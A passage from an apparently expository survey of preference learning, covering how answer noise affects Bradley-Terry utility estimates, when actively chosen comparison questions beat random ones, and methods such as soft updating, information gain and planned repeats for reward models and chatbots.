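The error changes decisions. If patient A would gain two more years and patient B has waited one year longer, he picks A 71% of the time, but the algorithm predicts 46%. More answers to the same two kinds of question won't help, because the fitted model already reproduces the percentages for both exactly. The algorithm would have to model lapses or ask about a wider range of gaps, where the mismatch would show.

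With more kinds of question, the Bradley-Terry model usually can't reproduce all the percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the fitted model minimises the average mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The mismatch is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a Bradley-Terry model can match every pair, the weights don't affect the result. Otherwise, two developers who ask the same person different mixtures of questions can end up with different utilities, even with unlimited data.

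Incorrect information about the options has a similar effect. In a simulation for *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the algorithm received slightly wrong descriptions of the options. More answers reduced the random error but not the error caused by the wrong descriptions.

A more flexible noise model can remove some of these biases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the amount of noise vary with the annotator and the context, and estimates it together with the reward. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests simulated learners that estimate both the shape of the noise and the person's preferences, instead of assuming the Bradley-Terry curve. Both approaches must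 estimate more from the same answers.

Choices alone can't separate noise from strength of preference completely. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers noise that varies from prompt to prompt, so that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)) / s)

where s is the amount of noise for that prompt. The choice probabilities depend only on the utility difference divided by s. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a poem and for advice about a medicine. She has a mild preference between the two poems, with a utility difference of 1, and judges them with a noise level of 1. The difference between the two pieces of advice is worth 3 to her, but she finds them hard to judge, and her noise level is 3. She will pick the better option 73% of the time in both cases, and a reward model trained on her choices will treat the two differences as equally important.

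## When chosen questions do no better than random ones

An algorithm that chooses its questions usually needs fewer answers than one that asks at random, but noisy answers can hurt its results more. It tends to ask people to compare nearly tied options, which they do least consistently. It also bases each question on the answers so far, so a mistake or a change of mind affects the later questions too. In simulations, these problems sometimes cancel the advantage of choosing questions, and the few tests with real people have had mixed results.

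### Asking about near-ties

Active query selection methods often look for pairs whose winner they can't predict. Zhao and Jun give the usual reason, that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative. But an answer can be hard to predict just because the algorithm hasn't learned the person's utility yet, and someone with a clear preference will still answer reliably. If the answer is hard to predict because the person finds the options almost equally good, they will answer nearly at random.

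As the estimate improves, the pairs that are tied under the estimated utility are increasingly the ones that are tied for the person. Take the woman who switches from patient B to patient A at around 300 extra days of life, and who makes more mistakes the closer a question is to 300. If an algorithm halves the range from 1 to 1,024 days each time and she answers correctly, it will ask these questions first:

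| Question | Extra days for patient A | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1% |
| 2 | 256 | 29% |
| 3 | 384 | 16% |
| 4 | 320 | 40% |
| 5 | 288 | 44% |
| 6 | 304 | 48% |

The chance that she gets all six right is about 10%. If the algorithm picked questions at random from the whole range, she would get about 7% of them wrong.

This doesn't make the random questions better, because a mistake at 304 days moves the estimate by only a few days. Random questions still require about five times as many answers as questions at the threshold. But that figure is for an algorithm that is given how her error rate depends on the gap, and some selection methods don't account for her errors when choosing questions.

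Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found this flaw in volume removal, a popular way to choose questions for teaching robots. Volume removal starts with many candidate utilities and picks the question that it expects to rule out the largest share of them. For two options, that share is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances of each answer, averaged over the candidates. The share reaches its maximum of one half whenever P(A) is 50%. This happens if half of the candidates predict A with near certainty and the other half predict B, which makes for an excellent question. It also happens if every candidate predicts a coin flip. Two identical options therefore get the highest possible score, although the answer would teach the algorithm nothing.

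For example, suppose a robot has to learn how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which look the same to most people.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 who watched a real robot. Half of the questions were chosen by volume removal and half by a method that also accounts for how confidently the person could answer. People found the volume removal questions harder, and in the two simulated tasks they more often could not tell the options apart with those questions.

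The paper tested random questions in its simulations but not in its user studies. In the simulations, volume removal led to more wrong answers than random questions did, while the other method led to slightly fewer. So an algorithm can choose questions without making them harder, but only if it accounts for the person's uncertainty.

### How one wrong answer misdirects the rest

An algorithm that discards every utility that contradicts an answer can't recover from a single mistake. Suppose the woman misreads only the first question, which asks about 512 extra days, and picks patient B although she prefers A. The algorithm discards the numbers from 1 to 512, including the true one, 300. It then asks about 768, 640, 576 and so on, down to 513. She correctly picks A all nine times, and each answer halves the remaining range until only 513 is left.

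Nine of her ten answers were right, but the estimate is 213 days too high. The nine As in a row are a warning sign, because only one of the 512 numbers from 513 to 1,024 would produce them. An algorithm that only discards candidates can't act on this warning, because it can't restore the ones it has discarded.

A mistake does less harm when the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Suppose the algorithm had asked about 50, 150, 250 and so on up to 950 days, and she had made her one mistake at 550. Any number from 251 to 350 contradicts only that answer, and every other number contradicts at least two. The number that fits best is therefore within about 50 days of the truth. A mistake at 350 would shift the estimate more, but still by only about 100 days.

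The damage is also smaller if the algorithm lowers the probability of utilities that an answer contradicts instead of discarding them. If it assumes a 10% error rate, her mistake at 512 reduces the probability that the number is 512 or lower from 50% to 10%. As long as each later question splits the remaining probability in half, every correct answer multiplies this probability by 1.8, raising it to 18%, 32% and then 58%. The search recovers after a few extra questions.

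A change of mind is harder to recover from, because many earlier answers are now out of date. Suppose her number moves from 300 to 700 after twenty questions. An algorithm that has narrowed its search to around 300 will keep choosing questions about numbers near 300 until enough new answers contradict the old ones. Random questions still cover the whole range, including numbers near 700. The old answers distort the estimate either way, but they don't affect which random questions come next.

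### Simulated people with unstable preferences

In the 2024 paper that set out the query loop, Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test how these problems affect active selection. Each setting had 50 simulated agents, which answered 5 to 50 questions comparing options with 3 to 15 features. Most agents had a linear utility, which is a weighted sum of the features. The researchers fitted a linear model to each agent's answers and checked how often it predicted the agent's choice in 1,000 new comparisons.

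They compared random questions with two active methods, both of which picked each question from 1,000 randomly generated pairs:

- The distance-to-boundary method picked the pair with the smallest utility difference under the current estimate.
- The Bayesian method picked the pair with the largest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the agent's utility.

Both methods beat random questions in every case when the agents had stable linear preferences and made no mistakes. The table shows what happened when the researchers dropped one of these assumptions:

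| Problem | Distance-to-boundary method | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | Better than random at low noise, about equal at high noise | Better than random, even at high noise |
| Preference noise | About equal to random at almost every level | About equal to random at almost every level |
| Sudden change after 10 questions, 5 features | Slow to recover | Soon better than random again |
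| Sudden change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Equal to random or worse | Equal to random or worse |
| Very different model class | Equal to random or worse | Mostly equal or worse, slightly better with many features |

For response noise, the researchers added a random number with standard deviation σ to the utility difference. With σ at 2, the Bayesian method began to do better than random questions after about 20 answers. For preference noise, they varied the agent's weights from question to question by an amount that depended on σ.

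However, the same σ causes many more errors with preference noise than with response noise. By a rough calculation, with ten features and a σ of 1, preference noise makes about 15% of answers to random questions wrong, compared with about 4% for response noise. Some of the contrast in the table may therefore come from the amount of noise.

The kind of noise probably also affects whether chosen questions do better than random ones. Larger tradeoffs make answers more consistent under response noise but not under preference noise, so under preference noise the Bayesian method has fewer pairs that are both informative and easy to answer.

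The sudden changes made agents use fewer features, more features or completely new weights. After a complete switch with five features, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within 20 questions on average. With ten features and a late change, both active methods stayed level with random questions or fell behind. Smaller changes, such as dropping all but the four most important features, did much less harm.

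None of the methods could do well right after a large change in preference, because they all kept fitting the old answers along with the new ones. The active methods may have had more trouble because they had learned the old preference better. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, but a developer would have to expect the change.

The results for the wrong model class came from three kinds of agent. Some followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over 50, whatever the exact age. Others gave a feature more weight when another was present. For example, they cared more about dependents if the patient was young. A third group used information that the algorithm didn't have. The active methods kept an advantage when the mismatch was small, such as when there were a few interactions among many features. As the mismatch grew, all three methods became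 less accurate and the gap between them shrank.

These simulations show that active selection can fail, but not how often it fails with real people. Someone choosing between kidney patients may give noisy answers, change her mind and follow if-then rules all at once. Keswani and colleagues call for studies that put both chosen and random questions to human participants.

### Reversed labels in a reward model

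Reward models learn from far more than 50 answers, so random mistakes have more chance to average out. Wu tested how many mistakes a reward model can tolerate, using a training set of 160,800 response pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, trained two types of reward model on the altered data, and tested them on pairs with their original labels.

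Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. From a fitted curve, Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and that reversing 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, and did not reach the level of guessing until 50% were reversed.

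A smaller gap is partly what the Bradley-Terry model should produce, though Wu treats it as a hidden failure. Suppose people prefer one response 60% of the time. If we reverse a quarter of the labels at random, the recorded share falls to 55%, and the gap in fitted utility halves from 0.41 to 0.20. The model still ranks the same response first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it hardly changes.

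The corruption did make the reward models less useful in practice. When Wu used them to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%.

The result most relevant to active selection is that the damage depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margin between responses or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the largest-margin pairs left most of it intact. The table shows how often the smaller model then favored a different response than a model trained on the original labels did.

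| Reversed labels | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | 11% |
| 30% at random | 20% |
| Clearest 30% | 23% |
| Closest 30% | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Wu's result is limited evidence against active selection because the reversals were much harsher than natural noise. Active selection often concentrates on close pairs, where people also make most of their mistakes. But someone who can barely tell two responses apart still picks the better one at least half the time, so even the noisiest natural labels on the closest 30% of pairs would make only about 15% of the whole dataset wrong. Natural noise can hide a weak preference, but only systematic errors can reverse one. Wu introduced such errors by making every label in that group the opposite of what the annotator chose.

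Random reversals may instead understate the harm from human error, because they tend to cancel out. If annotators shared a bias towards longer responses, their errors wouldn't cancel out, and test labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the bias.

Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already noisy before any were reversed. If so, the two halving points correspond to total error rates of about 23–26% and 36–38%.

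### Tests with human answers

Chosen questions have sometimes worked better than random ones with real people. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm*, studied preferences about which COVID-19 patients should get priority. They asked each of 193 online workers ten chosen questions and ten random ones, and made a recommendation from each set of answers. Of the 155 people who preferred one recommendation, 94 favored the one based on chosen questions and 61 the one based on random ones.

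A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The advantage is still modest, since 39% of those with a preference favored the result from random questions. The method also allows for inconsistent answers, so its success doesn't show that simpler active methods would do as well.

A larger study, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), recruited 960 people to test a method that learns which written responses or images a user likes. It found that improvements seen in simulations carried over to people. But its "random" baseline picks a response or image at random without asking any questions. Beating that baseline shows that asking people questions helps, but not that chosen questions do better than random ones.

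Research on essay marking shows how an active method can seem better than it is. In comparative judgement, judges compare pairs of essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a quality scale. Adaptive versions use earlier results to decide which essays to pair next. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays. When judges compared every possible pair from a subset of the essays, the reliability was 0.82. A non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, but its scale agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

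The inflated figure may have the same cause as the misdirected search for the woman's number. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared with other early winners. If it wins half of those comparisons, its estimated quality stays high, because its opponents also have high estimates. It is rarely compared with the weak essays that would expose the mistake. Early luck therefore spreads out the estimates, which makes the differences between essays look larger compared with the error.

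*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive pairing can greatly increase this bias. It reports that concerns about inflated reliability led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and the largest comparative judgement platform to stop investigating adaptive pairing. A developer who compares chosen with random questions should therefore test both on separate data instead of relying on each method's reported confidence.

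The most direct evidence against active selection with human answers comes from robotics. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained neural-network reward models for simulated control tasks. When they used labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods they tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Most earlier tests of active reward learning used simulated answers without errors, so they couldn't have revealed a problem caused by noise in human answers.

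Noise may be only one reason for this result. Active selection also needs a good estimate of what the reward model hasn't learned yet, and Zhou and Biyik describe getting one as a key challenge for large neural networks. If that estimate is poor, chosen questions could do no better than random ones even with perfect answers.

### Tests on language models

Random questions have also been hard to beat in training chatbots. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and random pairs in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and wrote new responses throughout training. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 judged the responses, so the experiment tested active selection without human noise.

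The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training. For harmlessness, they tested three language models with four judges. Chosen pairs gave the higher average win rate in six of these twelve combinations, and random pairs did in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs did better for all three models, in one case by 85% to 66%.

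Chosen pairs beat random pairs by the most where results from random pairs varied widely between runs. In some of those runs the model collapsed, losing much of its general ability, and choosing pairs seemed to prevent this. But win rates are unreliable when a model collapses. The judge preferred one collapsed model's responses more than 70% of the time, even though they were all empty.

Choosing pairs also made each round of training take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies the labels cheaply, but it could be worthwhile if choosing pairs saved hours of human work.

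Oh and colleagues suggest that chosen questions did no better than random ones because modern language models learn so much before preference training that random pairs of their responses are already informative enough. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain. Near-ties can't explain the result, because the method then picked the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. Oh and colleagues tested only this one method, so another might do better.

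The DeepMind experiments by Asghari and colleagues were much more favorable. They reduced the number of answers needed tenfold, though part of that reduction came from updating the models continually. The answers were simulated with exactly the kind of noise that the algorithm assumed, so the advantage could be smaller with human answers. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another way to choose training pairs for language models, predicts that different active methods will perform similarly when the data are very noisy.

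## Choosing questions with the noise in mind

An algorithm designed to handle wrong answers can avoid many of these failures. It never rules out a candidate utility completely, and it avoids questions that the person would answer almost at random. Both techniques depend on an assumption about how noisy the answers are, and most of the remaining problems arise when that assumption is wrong.

### Updating without ruling anything out

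In soft updating, each candidate utility u has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. After each answer, the algorithm calculates

new weight of u = old weight of u × P(answer given u) / total

where P(answer given u) is the chance that a person with utility u would give that answer, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. As long as the noise model gives every answer some chance, no weight reaches zero.

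If the woman whose true number is 300 days picks patient B by mistake at 512 extra days, the algorithm multiplies the weight of 300 by 0.014, the weight of 500 by 0.44 and the weight of 700 by 0.98. The weight of 300 falls far behind the others, but later answers can restore it.

When searching along a line, an algorithm usually asks next about the median, the point with half of the total weight on each side. After the woman's mistake at 512, an algorithm that assumes a 10% error rate asks next about 740 days instead of 768. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over an unreliable channel. It also cites a proof that the rule is the best way to reduce entropy, the standard measure of remaining uncertainty.

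Utilities with several features have no median. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, instead picks the question on which the weighted candidates split most evenly. For a slightly randomised version of this rule, he proves that after n answers

chance that the leading candidate is wrong ≤ N × e^−λn

where N is the number of candidates and λ depends on the error rate. If the woman answered wrongly 20% of the time on every question, λ could be at most 0.05, and about 200 answers would guarantee 95% confidence among 1,024 candidates. That is more than the 150 needed when repeating every question, and far more than the 41 or so that Gu and Xu's formula suggests. But Nowak's figure is a worst-case guarantee, and it grows more slowly than the cost of repetition. Doubling the number of candidates adds 14 answers, whereas a longer search by repetition needs more questions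 and more repeats of each.

The guarantee requires independent errors and an assumed error rate higher than the person's real rate on every question. In the example, assuming 33% gives the best guarantee, and assuming 20% or less gives none. The guarantee also becomes almost useless if close questions are much noisier than others. At 301 days, the woman's error rate under the Bradley-Terry model is 49.5%, and the same formula requires about 800,000 answers if that is the highest rate.

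### Information gain

Splitting the candidates evenly isn't enough to make a question useful, as volume removal showed. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person's utility, avoids this flaw. If each candidate predicts that the person will pick poem A with some probability p, then

information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

where H is the same entropy function as before, measured in bits. The first term is how uncertain the algorithm is about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the algorithm knew the person's utility, averaged over the candidates.

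| Candidates' predictions for poem A | H(average p) | Average H(p) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half say 60%, half say 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Half say 90%, half say 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All say 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in each of the first three rows, so a method that selects only for unpredictable answers rates them equally. Information gain is zero in the first row, because the answer would be a coin flip whichever candidate was right. In the third row, the person will probably answer consistently, and the answer will favor one half of the candidates over the other by 9 to 1. The variance of p, which Asghari and colleagues use to choose pairs of chatbot responses, ranks the four rows in the same order as information gain.

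Bıyık and colleagues used information gain in the robot study where they exposed the flaw in volume removal. An algorithm that picks the best single question each time, without planning ahead, is guaranteed to gather at least 95% of the information from the best possible sequence if it asks three times as many questions as that sequence contains. They also derive a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty in the same units as the gain, the algorithm should stop once no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

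In the user study, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information gain questions easier in all three tasks, by margins that would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. In the car and basket-tossing tasks, people then compared two movements, each optimised for the utility that one method had learned. On average, they preferred the one based on information gain. The study was small and didn't include random questions for comparison.

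### Asking only what a decision requires

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about a utility can be wasteful if a developer only needs to make one decision. Suppose 99 of 100 candidate utilities would lead to the same decision, and each question can only check whether one candidate is right. The developer needs to ask just one question, about the remaining candidate. An algorithm that tries to identify the exact utility could ask about the candidates in any order, and will take about 50 questions on average.

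*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) uses this example to motivate an algorithm called EC². The algorithm links every two candidates that would lead to different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two candidates' probabilities. An answer that rules out a candidate breaks all of that candidate's links. EC² asks the question whose answer will break links with the highest expected total weight.

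EC² allows for mistakes by making many copies of each candidate, each with its own full list of answers, some of them wrong. An answer rules out copies but not necessarily the candidate itself, so the effect is the same as soft updating. Because each copy's answers are fixed, the method can also represent persistent errors and errors that tend to occur together.

The expected number of questions is at most 2 × ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible strategy, where p is the probability of the rarest copy. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of possible mistakes grows. With 1,024 equally likely candidates and ten questions, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, all ten answers are wrong in the rarest copy, and the factor is about 61. With fifty questions, each candidate would need about a quadrillion copies, so the researchers developed a faster approximation,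 EffECXtive.

Even asking every question may not identify the utility, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also points out. EC² therefore aims for the decision the developer would make after seeing all the answers.

Golovin and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 simulated people, each of whom chose between lotteries according to one of four economic theories, with Bradley-Terry noise in their choices. The algorithms had to work out which theory each person followed. Three methods did significantly worse than asking random questions, including uncertainty sampling, which asks whichever question has the least predictable answer. Information gain did better than random, and EffECXtive did better still. When the algorithms also had to allow for different versions of each theory, information gain was marginally ahead.

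The researchers also gave 11 real people 30 questions each, chosen by EffECXtive. Seven of them seemed to be maximising their average payout. Nobody answered randomly chosen questions for comparison, so this part of the study shows that the method can run live but not that it needs fewer questions than random selection.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

An algorithm needs a noise model to calculate information gain, and the choice of model can change which question is best. Suppose the algorithm must learn whether a woman's weight on extra years of life is 0.6 or 0.4, with the rest on years of waiting. It can ask her about small or large tradeoffs. As in the earlier kidney example, preference noise makes her weight vary evenly by up to 0.22 either side of its average, while response noise leaves it fixed.

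| Patient A compared with patient B | Gain under response noise | Gain under preference noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 more year, has waited 1 fewer | 0.007 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Gains 5 more years, has waited 5 fewer | 0.16 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Gains 10 more years, has waited 10 fewer | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |

An algorithm that assumes response noise will choose the ten-year tradeoff. If she actually has preference noise, her answer will be a third as informative as the algorithm predicted, and the algorithm will update too far. It will treat a choice of patient A as 7 to 1 evidence for the higher weight, when the correct figure is less than 3 to 1. This may partly explain why the Bayesian method in Keswani and colleagues' simulations lost its advantage under preference noise.

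Underestimating the amount of noise has a similar effect. If an algorithm starts with equal weights and assumes the same error rate for every question, the leading candidate is the one that contradicts the fewest answers, whatever that rate is. But the rate determines how confident the algorithm is, and therefore what it asks next. Three correct answers were enough to recover from the woman's mistake at 512 days when the algorithm assumed an error rate of 10%, but it needs six if it assumes 1%.

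Persistent errors cause the same overconfidence. Suppose an algorithm assumes independent errors at a rate of 20%, and a person misreads a question the same way five times. The algorithm treats each answer as 4-to-1 evidence against the truth, so it treats all five as 1,024-to-1 evidence. An algorithm that allowed for persistence would count them as little more than one answer.

The model of the person's utility can also be wrong. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated people who accepted or rejected gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The algorithm assumed that people follow expected utility theory. When the simulated people did follow it, questions chosen by information gain led to good predictions sooner than random questions did. When they instead followed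 cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, 100 questions chosen this way led to systematically worse predictions than 100 random ones.

Chosen questions can do this because they cover the range of possible questions unevenly. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve may match that part well but be badly wrong elsewhere. Fitting the line to points from the whole curve gives a reasonable compromise.

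Setting the algorithm to assume more noise than there was reduced the problem. However, Sloman and colleagues used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a model can improve its score just by being less confident. In a simpler test with lines and curves, they found that almost all of the benefit came from the wider spread of the predictions and almost none from better questions. Assuming extra noise may therefore limit the damage without making the estimated utility much more accurate.

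### Estimating each person's noise

An algorithm can estimate each person's noise level instead of assuming one. A common way is to multiply the utility difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β, often called a rationality parameter, which is higher for more consistent people. The algorithm can't separate β from the size of the utility difference using choices alone, so it has to fix the scale of the utilities first, for instance by rescaling everyone's feature weights as Boerstler and colleagues did.

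Soft updating can then treat each combination of a utility and a noise level as a separate candidate. Suppose an annotator's error rate on a pair of poems is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. If she picks poem A eight times out of ten, the probability that her rate is 30% rises to about 76%. The same answers make it nearly certain that she prefers A.

Choosing questions becomes harder, because some questions mainly provide information about the noise. Bıyık and colleagues describe two solutions. The algorithm can maximise the information about the utility alone, averaged over the possible noise levels, but this takes much more computation. It can instead maximise the information about the utility and the noise level together, which is faster but uses some questions to learn the noise level, which nobody needs for its own sake.

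When several annotators are available, an algorithm can also choose whom to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects a conversation and an annotator together, using a separate β for each annotator. In a simulation, the researchers added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the β values, and the method remained stable. These errors affected only the selection of conversations and annotators, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm also used the wrong values to interpret the answers.

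Choosing annotators for their consistency also risks skewing which preferences the reward model learns. If the most consistent annotators like brief replies and the others like detail, the reward model will learn to prefer brevity. The method works best when annotators share the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they express them.

Noise can also differ between the features of one question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, gives each feature its own β in each question, so that the model can represent someone who notices how fast a robot arm moves but ignores how close it comes to a cup. The robot sets these values before asking, based on an assumption about what the person will pay attention to. If the person watches the cup instead, the algorithm will still treat her answer as evidence about speed.

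### Random questions as a safeguard

Mixing in random questions protects against a wrong model, and Sloman and colleagues recommend adding some exploratory questions for this reason. Nowak gives a precise recipe, which divides the budget into three equal parts:

1. Ask chosen questions, and fit one model to the answers.
2. Ask random questions, and fit a second model to those answers.
3. Ask random questions on which the two models disagree, and keep the model that gets more of them right.

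With n questions in total, the final model's expected error rate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two models. This margin is one percentage point for 30,000 questions but 24 points for 50, so the guarantee means little for a short questionnaire. The recipe may still help, because step 3 concentrates on the questions that can separate the two models.

If the chosen questions were working well, giving them only a third of the budget would roughly triple the number of answers the developer needs. This increase is modest because the developer keeps any exponential saving. A smaller share of random questions would require fewer extra answers and could still reveal a problem. It would also provide a fair test of accuracy, which the chosen questions can't do because they are unrepresentative.

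### Discounting old answers

Soft updating normally assumes that the utility never changes. If it does change, the algorithm can reduce the influence of old answers by raising every weight to a power d slightly below 1 before each update:

new weight of u = (old weight of u)^d × P(answer given u) / total

With d at 0.95, an answer from 20 questions ago counts 36% as much as a new one. If a person changes her mind after a long series of questions, her old answers make up less than half of the evidence after 14 new ones. Raising the weights to a power below 1 also makes them more even, so the algorithm again asks about a wider range of options.

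The drawback is a permanent loss of precision when preferences are stable. In the kidney example, however many questions the woman answered, the standard error of her number would level off at about 16 days, the same as with only 39 answers. A developer has to choose d by guessing how quickly people's preferences change.

To handle sudden changes, the algorithm can also share out a little weight, say 1%, equally among all candidates before each question. Suppose the woman's number moves from 300 to 700 when the weight of 700 has fallen to a billionth. With an assumed error rate of 10%, it would take ten answers that fit 700 but not 300 for 700 to overtake 300. If the algorithm shares out 1% each time, the weight of 700 can't fall below about one in 100,000, and six such answers are enough.

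Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose answers become less noisy over time, as might happen when people get used to the questions. Under response noise, the active methods did much better relative to random questions than they had with constant noise. Under preference noise, they beat random questions only when the noise was fairly small. The simulations didn't test discounting, and neither result shows how well it would work with real people.

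### Active selection for language models

Early work on choosing questions for chatbots treated the problem as a contextual dueling bandit, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two responses to a prompt, learns which one wins, and tries to find good responses while making few poor choices. Zhao and Jun credit Mehta and colleagues (2023) with one of the first versions for RLHF, and Ji, He and Gu (2024) developed another in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Asghari and colleagues put the savings reported in this earlier literature at two to five times. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under a new way of choosing comparisons, the total shortfall from using worse responses while learning grows only polynomially with the parameters of the problem.

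Asghari and colleagues report a larger, tenfold saving, and they project a thousandfold saving at a million answers by extending a fitted curve far beyond the 200,000 answers in their experiments. The same simulator supplied the training answers and evaluated the final models, so the results show how quickly the algorithm learned the simulator's preferences.

The question that reveals most about a preference may not be the best one for training a chatbot. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt and compared ways of choosing which two responses to label. A large language model supplied the labels. They then used each set of labels to fine-tune a chatbot by direct preference optimisation and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement on standard tests, where a perfect score is 1.

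| Pair chosen for labelling | Improvement in chatbot | Improvement in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain winner produced a worse chatbot than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model about as good. Pairs with a large expected gap between the two responses produced the best chatbot and the best reward model. With these pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better chatbot than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

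These gains are weaker evidence of preference learning than they seem. The researchers also tried always pairing a response from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model and assuming that the large model's response was better. This needed no labels, and it improved the chatbot by 0.137, more than any other method. The reward model improved by only 0.100, so the method was a poor way to learn to predict preferences. For the chatbot, though, having a clearly good and a clearly bad example seems to have mattered more than learning anything new about the judge's preferences.

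Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with a large estimated gap, but found no consistent advantage over random pairs. One likely reason is that all the responses to a prompt came from the model in training. They probably differed much less in quality than responses from 30 different models, so there was less to gain from choosing among them.

*CoAct* (2026) sends only selected pairs to a trusted source for labeling and adds AI-generated labels for others. This could save human work on easy pairs, but if the AI labels share a bias, adding more of them will reinforce it.

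Wide-gap pairs might work even better with human labels, because people answer clear questions most consistently. But neither Melikidze and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues collected human labels. A reward model trained mostly on clear cases would also have little evidence about close ones.

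## Ways of asking that reduce or reveal inconsistency

A selection rule determines which poems to compare, but a developer also has to decide how to ask about them. She can repeat some pairs, offer more answers than A and B, time the answers, or let people revise them. Some of these changes make answers more consistent, while others only show where the noise is.

### Planned repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues want preference datasets to include checks on what the answers mean. The simplest check is to ask some questions twice, though each repeat takes the place of a new question.

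For learning someone's general taste, asking about a new pair is usually more useful than repeating an old one. An answer can differ from what the fitted utility predicts because something about the pair causes the same error every time, such as a joke the model has no feature for, or because the person slipped on that occasion. Repeating the pair averages out only the second kind of error, while asking about new pairs averages out both. If the two kinds of error are equally large, a second answer to the same pair adds only a third as much information as the first.

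The table applies this to an annotator who gives 100 answers and has a switching rate of 25%. The last column does not account for differences between annotators.

| Plan for 100 answers | Worth this many new pairs | Margin of error for her switching rate | Margin for the average of 50 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs once | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 80 pairs once, 10 pairs twice | 93 | 27 points | 4 points |
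| 60 pairs once, 20 pairs twice | 87 | 19 points | 3 points |
| 50 pairs twice | 67 | 12 points | 2 points |

Repeating 20 pairs is a reasonable default. It gives up the equivalent of 13 new questions, or fewer if most errors are slips. Twenty repeats are enough to distinguish a very consistent annotator from one who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. Ten are plenty for a developer who only needs the average across annotators.

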